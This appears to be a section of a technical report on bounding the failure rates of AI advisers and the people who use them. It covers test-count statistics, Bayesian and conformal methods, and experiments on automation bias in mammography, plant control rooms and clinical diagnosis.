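There is evidence that people do adapt. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI tools said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. One began checking more after an AI cited a nonexistent article. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues in which more automation improved routine performance but worsened performance after the automation failed. That comparison concerns how much of the task the machine does, which is not quite the same as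 how often it is right.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports an experiment that did vary reliability, with mixed results. People whose display gave the most insight into the advice rejected wrong advice less often when the automation was more reliable, but reliability had no clear effect on rejections over the whole experiment. Participants also succeeded more often with correct advice when it came from the more reliable automation (93% against 88%). If this happens in practice, a more reliable machine also lowers P(Hf|Ms), which lowers the supposed floor.

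Strigini and colleagues raise the objection themselves and say that their graph of system failure against machine failure is a good guide only for small changes. One of their two replies is that, in screening, readers may see too few of the aid's misses to notice any difference. The example supports this. Among 10,000 screened women there are fewer than 100 cancers, of which the original aid would miss about ten and the version improved on difficult cases about seven, a difference too small for any reader to detect from experience.

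Their other reply is that the alternative, a realistic trial of every new version, may not be feasible. With an explicit model, an analyst can at least include what psychologists know about adaptation and see how much it matters. Suppose, in the mammography example, that after the aid improves on difficult cases, readers rely on it so heavily that they miss every difficult cancer it fails to prompt. This would reduce the gain of 0.0185 by only 0.0004, because such failures have become rare. Readers would also have to miss 47% of the unprompted easy cancers, up from 18%, before the gain disappeared. Complacency about missing prompts is therefore unlikely to cancel this improvement.

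The prediction is more sensitive to P(Hf|Ms), which people who raise the objection usually leave out. The improved aid succeeds on 93% of cancers, so if readers' failure rate on those rose by only two percentage points, the whole gain would be lost. For the improvement on easy cases, a rise of about a quarter of a point would cancel the gain. Few trials could detect a change that small, so nobody can say whether the easy-case version helps.

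P(Hf|Ms) could plausibly get worse. Designers can often reduce an aid's misses by making it more sensitive, but it then produces more false prompts. Readers see false prompts all day because almost all of their patients are healthy, so the argument that they will not notice the change no longer holds. They may respond by taking all prompts less seriously, including correct ones. The argument also depends on errors coming to light slowly, as they do in screening, where a missed cancer may go undiscovered for a long time. A panel operator who follows a wrong diagnosis during an alarm flood may find out the same day, and is then unlikely to treat the next suggestion the same way.

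## What testing the model alone can bound

The machine's failure rate, P(Mf), is the only part of the conditional model that engineers can measure without an operator. They give the machine cases whose right answers they know and count a failure whenever its suggestion is wrong or missing. These tests can bound how often people will receive bad suggestions, but they cannot show what people will do with the suggestions they get.

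### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on every test and the tests are independent. It then passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it has passed them all, the 95% upper bound *U* on its failure rate is the value at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *U*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *U* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, so 3,000 clean tests support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 at 95% confidence. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the exact minimum, 2,995, for a detector of AI-written text, and the same formula applies to anything that either passes or fails. For other confidence levels, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the full expression over the "rule of three".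 The 3 becomes 3.7 at 97.5% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

If the model fails some tests, engineers can use the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound. It is the failure rate at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would have a 5% chance of occurring. For 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.0010 with no failures, 0.0016 with one and 0.0035 with five. The table shows how many tests a claim requires at 95% confidence.

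| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

The 95% confidence level applies to the method, not to this particular model. If engineers repeated the whole test campaign many times, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true failure rate. They must choose the number of tests in advance, because stopping whenever the results look good requires a different calculation.

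It is harder to ensure that the tests are independent. Suppose the 3,000 tests are snapshots from only 30 alarm floods, and the model either handles a whole flood correctly or misreads all of it. Then there are effectively only 30 tests, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

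A clean run may also be weaker evidence than it looks. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examines tests that try to provoke harmful output from language models, and compares how likely a clean run is at different failure rates. With 520 tests, a clean run is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 1 in 200 as if it is 1 in 100, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only about 1.3 times as likely at 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 1,000, so it does little to distinguish those two rates.

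### Adding what the assessor already knows

Tests are rarely the only evidence about a model. A Bayesian assessor starts with a probability distribution for *p*, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. If the prior treats all values of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after *k* demands without a failure, the chance of no failure in the next *m* is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + *m* + 1). After 4,602 demands without a failure, the chance of none in the next 46 is 99%.

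Few assessors could defend that prior, or any other complete prior distribution. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation gives the least favourable conclusion among all the priors that fit those beliefs.

Suppose an assessor is 80% sure, before any tests, that *p* is at most 1 in 10,000, and wants to be 95% sure that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the 80% exactly at 1 in 10,000, because a clean run is less likely there than at any lower rate. It puts the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000, where an unacceptable model is most likely to pass. After *n* clean tests, the assessor's confidence is therefore at least

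0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

An assessor who starts with 80% confidence reaches 95% after 1,731 failure-free tests, compared with 2,995 without a prior. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 3,270, so a weak prior doesn't reduce the number of tests needed.

The savings can be decisive where tests are expensive. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) propose the method in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* because road tests alone would require infeasible mileages to establish very low accident rates. But the 80% needs supporting evidence. For conventional software, this might include design reviews and code analysis. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) observes that machine learning rules out most established methods of gaining assurance. A strong prior is therefore often hardest to justify for the systems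 that most need one.

Caution can also greatly increase the amount of testing needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, start from the uniform prior but keep only the probabilities it gives to three ranges of *p*. In one of their cases, this raises the number of clean demands needed for the 99% claim from 4,602 to 46,861.

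After a failure, engineers might fix the fault, discard the earlier results and run another 4,602 demands. In 1997 Littlewood and Wright showed that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. Under the uniform prior, this requires 9,229 demands in all. The precaution seems especially apt for a neural network, since engineers cannot find and correct a faulty line of code.

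### Tests have to resemble real use

All these bounds apply to the mix of cases in the test set. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% when nine in ten test pictures show cats and 86% when nine in ten show dogs. Reweighting either result to Germany's mix of cats and dogs gives 90.7%.

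Reweighting an upper bound is less forgiving than reweighting an average. Suppose alarm floods make up 10% of an adviser's demands in real use but only 1% of its 3,000 tests, all of them clean. There are then 2,970 routine tests and 30 floods, and each class needs its own bound. For both bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, the analyst can split the 5% allowance for error and calculate each at 97.5%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests such a split for software that must satisfy several critical limits at once. The routine bound is 0.0012 and the flood bound is 0.116, so the overall bound is

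0.9 × 0.0012 + 0.1 × 0.116 = 0.013

That is about 13 times the 0.001 that the pooled tests seemed to support. If the engineers had drawn the 3,000 cases at random from real use, 0.001 would have been correct.

To estimate the failure rate in the field, a test set needs cases in the proportions found in real operation, even if it covers every type of case. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that even complete coverage of an autonomous vehicle's scenarios leaves the residual risk unknown. They propose estimating the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real operation. They also question whether finding more faults makes a system much safer. In a study of large IBM systems, more than 60% of the faults were of a kind that causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation.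 Tests that concentrate on difficult cases help find weaknesses, but their failure rate can't be taken as the rate in the field.

However, nobody knows the demand profile exactly. Burton (2022) argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that any measured failure rate therefore only approximates the rate in operation. Wiesbrock addresses this with an explicit model of the environment. Engineers specify how common each condition is and how conditions depend on one another, and algorithms then generate test cases in those proportions. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares the test set with limited data from real operation and gives the degree of match as an interval. The interval could be wide for alarm floods, because a plant may have records of only a few floods.

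### From machine failures to wrong decisions

The most pessimistic assumption about people is that they decide wrongly every time the machine fails. Setting P(Hf|Mf) to 1 in the conditional model gives a bound that needs no data on the acceptance of wrong advice:

P(Hf) ≤ P(Mf) + P(Hf|Ms)

The bound is crude when the machine fails often. For the mammography aid it is 0.26, while the actual failure rate in the field example is 0.19. For a machine that fails at most once in 1,000 demands, the pessimism adds at most 0.001 to the bound. If operators also err on 2% of demands after correct advice, a rate that tests of the model alone cannot measure, P(Hf) is at most 0.021, and a perfect machine would lower that limit only to 0.02.

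Data on acceptance can tighten the part of the risk that comes from wrong advice. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, and in a separate experiment people accept 12 of 40 *planted errors*, wrong suggestions that the experimenters inserted on purpose. The chance of a suggestion that is both wrong and accepted is P(Mf) × P(Hf|Mf). With each factor bounded at 97.5%, both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence:

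P(Mf) ≤ 0.00123 and P(Hf|Mf) ≤ 0.465

P(Mf) × P(Hf|Mf) ≤ 0.00123 × 0.465 ≈ 0.0006

*agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to AI agents, divides the error allowance between two exact limits in the same way. The combined limit is only modestly lower than the 0.001 from the model tests alone. The observed acceptance rate was 30%, but 40 trials are too few to rule out a true rate of 46%.

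The calculation assumes that people accept real machine failures no more often than the planted ones. The planted errors must therefore be as plausible as real failures and appear in similar cases, under similar time pressure. The participants must resemble the operators, and expecting errors must not make them unusually alert. The 40 responses must also be independent, which is doubtful if four people gave ten each.

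A clean test record makes it especially hard to judge whether the planted errors are plausible. The model has not failed in 3,000 tests, so the experimenters must invent errors instead of copying real ones. If they invent obvious ones, the acceptance bound of 0.465 may be far too low. The product would be 0.00098 at an acceptance rate of 80% and 0.00123 at 100%. The second figure is slightly worse than the bound without the experiment, because part of the error allowance was used for the acceptance bound.

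### Lists of answers with a guaranteed error rate

So far the engineers have measured how often the model's output is wrong. With *conformal prediction*, they instead choose the error rate, and the model produces a list of possible answers that contains the right one with a specified probability. The list is longer when the model's confidence is lower. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) illustrates this with pictures of a fox squirrel. The 99% lists all include "fox squirrel", and the lists for harder pictures also include other labels.

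Suppose an adviser diagnoses plant upsets, and the engineers want a 90% guarantee. They set aside 99 past upsets that have known causes and were not in the model's training data. They score each upset as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true cause, so a high score means a bad diagnosis. They take the 90th smallest score as the cutoff. When a new upset occurs, the screen lists every cause whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

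The guarantee rests on *exchangeability*, the assumption that the 100 upsets, old and new, could have come in any order with equal probability. If so, the true cause's score in the new upset is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which would put the true cause on the list. The model need not be accurate, but a poor one will produce long lists. A 99.9% guarantee, however, requires at least 999 past upsets, because with fewer the list has to include every possible cause.

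*Conformal risk control*, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, extends the idea to other kinds of error. The engineers define a loss between 0 and 1 for each case, which must never increase as the list grows. They then choose the shortest lists that satisfy

(total loss on the *n* past cases + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

The added 1 treats the next case as though it had the worst possible loss.

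Straitouri and colleagues use this method to limit counterfactual harm (errors that a person would have avoided alone) when people must choose from the list. Their stronger assumption is that shortening a list misleads nobody unless it removes the right answer. Under that assumption, the loss is 1 when the person was right alone and the list omits the right answer, and 0 otherwise. With 199 cases and a limit of 5%, developers can allow nine losses of 1, because (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05. With a limit of 1%, they can allow only one.

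Their weaker assumption, which experiments can check, makes the limit harder to meet. The developers must also count the cases in which the person was wrong when working alone and the list contains the right answer, since some of these might conceal harm. That count grows with the length of the lists, and for some tasks no setting will meet the limit. Even a list of every possible answer, which has no effect on people's decisions and so harms nobody, would fail a 5% limit if people working alone err more than 5% of the time.

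Straitouri and colleagues tried the method on decisions by 145 people who had identified objects in noisy pictures, with 16 possible answers. They left out the noisiest pictures, on which people did poorly. They calibrated the lists on a tenth of the remaining pictures, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 50 times with different splits. The method usually selected settings that kept harm within the limit, but it often rejected some safe ones too. Every setting that removed any answers caused some harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded a limit of 1%. They found the same pattern in another data set, with 194,407 decisions by 2,751 people who had chosen from such lists. Recognising objects in pictures is a very different task from diagnosing a plant upset.

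The guarantee is an average over new cases and over the possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can leave a particular system above its limit. It also does not hold separately for each case or type of case. If one upset in ten is an alarm flood, lists that contain the right cause in 99% of routine upsets and 59% of floods satisfy a 95% guarantee, but that figure is of little use to an operator during a flood. If floods came to make up half of all upsets, the lists would contain the right cause only 79% of the time. The National Academies say that engineers have to calibrate a model's uncertainty to the conditions after deployment, and that theory built on a single fixed distribution breaks down when conditions change.

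### Withholding suggestions at run time

A designer can also stop some bad suggestions before the operator sees them. The simplest filter withholds a suggestion when the model's confidence is low. This replaces wrong advice with no advice, which is still a machine failure if someone needed a suggestion. Whether the change helps depends on the operator.

Suppose the control-room adviser, which is wrong on 50 of 1,000 demands, has a filter that withholds 100 suggestions, 40 of them wrong. The share of wrong suggestions among those shown falls from 5% to 1.1%. On the 100 demands without advice, an operator with an unaided error rate of one in ten makes 10 wrong decisions. If she had seen the withheld suggestions and accepted eight in ten of the wrong ones, she would have made about 33 wrong decisions, so the filter prevents about 23. If she had accepted only one in ten of the wrong ones, she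 would have made about 5, so the filter adds about 5. Cases that confuse the model may also be hard for people, in which case the unaided error rate would be higher and the filter less attractive.

Engineers can bound the failure rate among the cases a filter lets through by applying the exact binomial bound to those cases alone. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) does this for a router that sends some cases to a simpler, interpretable model. If none of 300 routed cases is unsafe, the 90% upper bound on the unsafe share is 0.8%. If 10 of 100 are unsafe, the bound is 15%. A stricter filter lets fewer cases through, so the same test campaign supports a weaker claim about them.

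Another kind of filter uses one model to check another. One model supplies an interval for, say, the feed rate, and the screen shows the other model's exact value only if it lies inside that interval. If the interval is 30–50% of normal feed, the operator would see a recommendation of 45% but not one of 80%. The adviser by Abbas and colleagues already has an influence diagram and a learned component that could fill these roles. The check can catch gross errors in the learned component, but it will not catch a wrong value inside the interval or an error in both models caused by the same false valve signal. Multiplying the two models' failure rates would leave out that common-cause failure.

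Out-of-distribution alarms are meant to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data. Burton lists suppressing outputs for such inputs among the common safeguards that act after the model. The National Academies explain that these alarms are never perfect because a neural network learns to represent only the features that its training task required. If a new kind of object differs from the familiar ones in some other respect, the network may represent it as familiar, and the alarm then does not trigger. Engineers can withhold some known kinds of input from training and count how many the alarm catches, but the result applies to future novel inputs only if the withheld ones are representative of them, which nobody can check before deployment.

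False alarms are a further problem. Suppose one case in 1,000 is novel, and the alarm detects 90% of novel cases but also goes off in 2% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 cases, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 2,000. An operator who finds that only one alarm in 23 is justified may well start to ignore them. If the alarm suppresses suggestions automatically, she needlessly loses about 2,000 of them.

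Records of a run-time monitor's failures need to show whether each was a false alarm or a miss. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a vehicle monitor that either allows or overrides a planned manoeuvre. An assessor reaches 95% confidence in the monitor after a long clean run, and then it fails once. If the record does not show which type of failure occurred, a finite number of further clean results restores the 95%. If it shows a miss, and the assessor cannot set any minimum on how often a good monitor misses, no number of clean results can restore it. Under the least favourable prior, a good monitor then fails only by false alarms, so a single miss proves that this one is bad. The less detailed record therefore leads to the more optimistic conclusion, even though the method is designed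 to be cautious. The type of failure can be hard to establish, because a safe outcome after the monitor intervenes does not show that the intervention was necessary.

### Rare events, drift and updates

Tests that match the demand profile contain few rare events. If an event occurs once in 10,000 demands, there is a 74% chance that it does not appear in 3,000 tests drawn from real use, so a model that always fails in that event could pass them all. The bound of 1 in 1,000 may still hold for the model's overall failure rate, but the rare event may be the one that destroys the plant. The National Academies note that machine learning tends to trade accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, and they recommend separate performance targets for each scenario, with lower error rates where the harm would be greater.

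Running more tests of the same kind soon becomes impractical. Kaur calculates that when a failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean tests would not halve its odds relative to a rate half as large. She finds more promise in tests that separate good models from bad ones more sharply. In her example, if a test campaign provokes a failure in 90% of bad models but only 10% of good ones, a campaign with no failures provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean ordinary tests. For an adviser, this would mean deliberately constructing the rare upset. The result is evidence about how the model handles that upset, but an estimate of the overall risk still needs to include how often the upset occurs.

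Drift, a change in the environment after the tests, can also change the failure rate. The National Academies give the example of an imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used on a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans. If only the mix changes, the analyst can reweight the bounds for each class. In the example with 30 tested floods, an increase in floods from 10% to 20% of demands would raise the overall bound from 0.013 to 0.024. Reweighting cannot help when a class itself changes, for instance because a new sensor reads differently during floods, or when a new class appears.

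Old evidence is still useful after such a change if there is reason to think the new conditions are no worse. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a vehicle that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving, and the assessor is 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be 84% sure that the vehicle fails in at most 1 summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this confidence to 90%. They calculate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and that more winter driving would add very little.

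That calculation assumes the software doesn't change, and extending it to software updates is future work. An update may correct one failure and introduce others anywhere in the model's range, so the belief that the new version is no worse needs separate evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that test results support a reliability claim only for the version tested. Under that rule, the count of clean tests for an adviser updated monthly would restart at zero every month.

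Running 3,000 stored cases again takes little effort, but the bound requires cases that played no part in the model's development. If developers corrected the model after seeing its failures on a test set, a clean result on that set may show only that they fixed those failures. They need new cases with known answers, which may take years to collect for rare upsets. The acceptance bound of 0.465 may also no longer hold, because the new version can make different mistakes and explain them more persuasively. To establish a new bound, someone has to bring operators back and plant new errors.

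## Experiments that give people wrong advice

An experiment that gives people wrong advice also needs to test them with correct advice and with no advice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that operators diagnose plant upsets in a simulator. For each upset, a third of the operators get no advice, a third get the correct diagnosis and a third get a wrong one, and the groups swap conditions from one upset to the next. The operators decide wrongly on 20% of upsets without advice, 8% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. These rates estimate the unaided error rate *u*, P(Hf|Ms) and P(Hf|Mf), respectively. If the adviser is wrong on 5% of real upsets, operators who use it should decide wrongly on 0.08 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.05 ≈ 10% of them, about half the rate without advice.

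An experiment that omits one of these conditions can mislead. Without the wrong-advice group, it would show the adviser cutting errors from 20% to 8%, a reduction that applies only if the advice is always correct. Wrong advice adds 30 percentage points to the error rate, because operators get 50% of upsets wrong with it and would get 20% of the same upsets wrong unaided. Without the unaided group, the full 50% could be mistaken for the harm done by wrong advice.

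Experimenters can invent the wrong advice or reuse a model's real mistakes. They can add an invented error to any case and show it to a randomly chosen half of the participants, which makes the comparison with the other half fair. Reusing real mistakes is more realistic, but the cases a model gets wrong are often hard for people too. Experimenters therefore need unaided decisions on those cases to separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the case.

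*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount contrary information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem the aid did not flag.

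### Mammograms with missing prompts

By 2000, Skitka's laboratory experiments had found errors of omission among students who received wrong computer advice in simulated aviation tasks. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, wanted to estimate P(Hf|Mf) for their model of breast screening. A British trial of the same computer aid had included only about 16 cancers that the aid missed, so the researchers assembled a new set of 60 cases with 30 cancers. The aid had missed 20 of the cancers, marking only the wrong places on 11 and nothing on 9.

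Twenty film readers who knew the aid from the trial examined the new set with the aid's prompts and recalled only 52% of the cancers. The researchers could not tell from this low figure whether the aid had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to see, so they asked 19 other readers to examine the same films without prompts. These readers recalled 68% of the cancers.

| Correct decisions | With the aid | Without the aid |
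|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy cases with no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

On the 20 cancers that the aid missed, readers failed 61% of the time with the aid and 43% without it. P(Hf|Mf) was about 0.61 on these films, but the aid's failures seem to have added only 18 percentage points to the readers' failure rate.

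Readers with the aid recalled fewer patients in every row, including healthy patients. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the absence of prompts reassured them. The aid placed an average of about two prompts on each case, most of them false, so an unmarked film stood out. Readers may therefore have searched it less thoroughly or dismissed a suspicious feature that the computer had not marked.

But the researchers had not assigned readers to the two groups at random, and readers in the aided group may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That could explain much of the table, though the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers is far larger than the others. Senior readers re-examined the cancers knowing where they were, and their answers suggested that six were probably invisible on the films. The gap persists without those six, with aided readers recalling 33% of the unmarked cancers and unaided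 readers 54%.

Several readers did not notice how much worse the aid performed on this set. It missed two-thirds of the cancers, compared with about 30% in the earlier trial. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire about the difference, four thought the aid had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its prompts more useful than before.

The earlier trial had involved 50 readers and 180 cases, 60 of them cancers. Each reader examined every case with and without the aid, at least a week apart, and the trial found no significant effect on average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, suspected that benefits and harms had cancelled out. Using only the unaided readings, they measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it, and each reader's discriminating ability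 by the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy patients recalled. They then fitted a regression model for each condition to predict the chance of a correct recall from these two measures. The difference between the two models' predictions is the estimated effect of the aid.

With the aid, the 44 less discriminating readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The 6 most discriminating readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones (3.4 to 25.7). These changes amount to roughly 32 more correct recalls in 1,977 readings for the first group and 13 fewer in 89 for the second. The aid had correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones.

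Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. They drew the lines between "easy" and "difficult" and between the two groups of readers after seeing where the estimated effect changed, so the intervals make the result look more certain than it is. They also picked the six best readers by their scores without the aid, and people selected for a high score tend to do worse the next time. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers recalled. But the correlation narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.08), so this is weak reassurance. The aid, the R2 ImageChecker, dates from the 1990s, and a modern one with fewer false prompts might affect readers differently. The re-analysis is better evidence that an average of zero can hide harm than for the figure of 14.5 points.

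### Control rooms with good advice

The most detailed experiments on AI advice for process operators used a simulated formaldehyde plant. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu and colleagues analysed data from 87 participants in four groups. The first group had paper procedures and unranked alarms. The second had paper procedures and a system that ranked the alarms and filtered out unimportant ones. The third had ranked alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these and an AI adviser. Comparing each group with the one before it shows the effect of each change.

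Every participant faced three upsets. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand. In another, the nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. In the hardest, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off an alarm flood, and the participant had to keep the plant running for 18 minutes until a field operator could repair the fault.

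With the AI adviser, participants reacted and recovered faster in the two simpler upsets, and outcomes were significantly better in one of them. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that they acknowledged more alarms. The adviser did not significantly change the error rate in any of the three upsets. Errors fell significantly only when the alarms were ranked, during the flood (*p* = 0.034). That was one of about 30 comparisons between those two groups, so it could be chance.

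The groups were too small to show that the AI has no effect on errors. With 21 people in each, a fall in the error rate from 50% to 30% would have been statistically significant only about one time in four. Still, the clearest benefits appeared in the upsets that operators could handle most easily without help.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, looked more closely at workload. Some of their 47 participants, all graduate students, may also have been in the larger study. Participants with the adviser recovered the plant faster and reported a lower workload than those without it, but the consequences of the upsets were nearly the same in both groups. Eye tracking showed they looked more at the suggestion box than at the procedures. They also scored lower on situational awareness, although the paper's abstract reports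 an increase.

Neither comparison measures how often operators accept wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treat the adviser's control values as optimal and count a participant's departure from them as an error. This is reasonable when the advice is right, but an operator who correctly rejected wrong advice would get a bad score. The experiments therefore compare the unaided error rate with P(Hf|Ms) and do not estimate P(Hf|Mf). The researchers could add the missing condition by sending the adviser a false valve signal in some simulator runs.

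### Doctors with wrong suggestions

Medical researchers have tested wrong advice more directly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Dratsch's team asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and showed them suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 of these suggested ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

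| Radiologists | Correct after a correct suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. A test that used only correct suggestions would have made the three groups look equally safe. However, a wrong rating does not always mean a missed cancer, because some neighbouring categories lead to the same follow-up. The comparison also does not show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made without the suggestions.

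*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial with a language model, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

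The doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages understate the effect of an error, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If that group got 90.5% of the cases with sound recommendations right, it got about 62% of those with flawed ones right. P(Hf|Mf) would then be about 0.38, compared with a failure rate of 0.10 after correct advice. P(Hf|Mf) was presumably higher among doctors who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

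This trial had no unaided group, so it cannot show whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline.

The fullest set of numbers comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built an assistant that looks up dermatology texts and cites them in its answers. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 questions alone, then saw the assistant's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own answer. The assistant's mistakes were real errors, not ones planted by the researchers. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

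Each doctor answered before and after the advice, so the experiment shows directly which errors the advice corrected and which it caused. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right, 23 changed from right to wrong and 105 stayed wrong. The published counts also let readers calculate the doctors' error rates separately for the assistant's right and wrong answers.

| | Assistant right (644 decisions) | Assistant wrong (92 decisions) |
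|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong before the advice | 171 (27%) | 44 (48%) |
| Doctor wrong after the advice | 67 (10%) | 61 (66%) |

The questions the assistant got wrong were also harder for the doctors, who got 48% of them wrong alone, so the same data can yield very different figures for the effect of wrong advice. P(Hf|Mf) is 66%, which is 18 points above the unaided rate. The doctors also abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers they gave when the assistant was wrong, or 35% (22 to 49%). The 66% is the right figure for estimating residual risk, and the 18 points for comparing with the baseline. An analyst who uses the paper's 35% as P(Hf|Mf) will underestimate the risk by almost half.

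The 35% is an average of two very different rates. Doctors gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%) when they thought at least one source supported the assistant's wrong answer, but in 2 of 25 (8%) when they thought none did. These rates are close to the pessimistic (eight in ten) and optimistic (one in ten) views of the control-room operator. However, Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random. Doctors who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support for another, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

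Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) used another method to separate influence from coincidence in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI system listened to all of them and proposed diagnoses, but the doctors saw its proposals in only about half of the consultations, chosen at random. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% of the time if not.

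The doctors never saw the AI's suggestions, so they could not have followed them, yet a naive measure of acceptance would have attributed many of their errors to the AI. One reason the doctors and the AI made the same errors may be that the AI received only the answers to questions the doctor chose to ask. A doctor who pursued the wrong line of enquiry would then have steered the AI towards the same mistake. Tests on written cases would miss this common cause. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, 0.89 to 5.19), and one author works for the company that makes the system.

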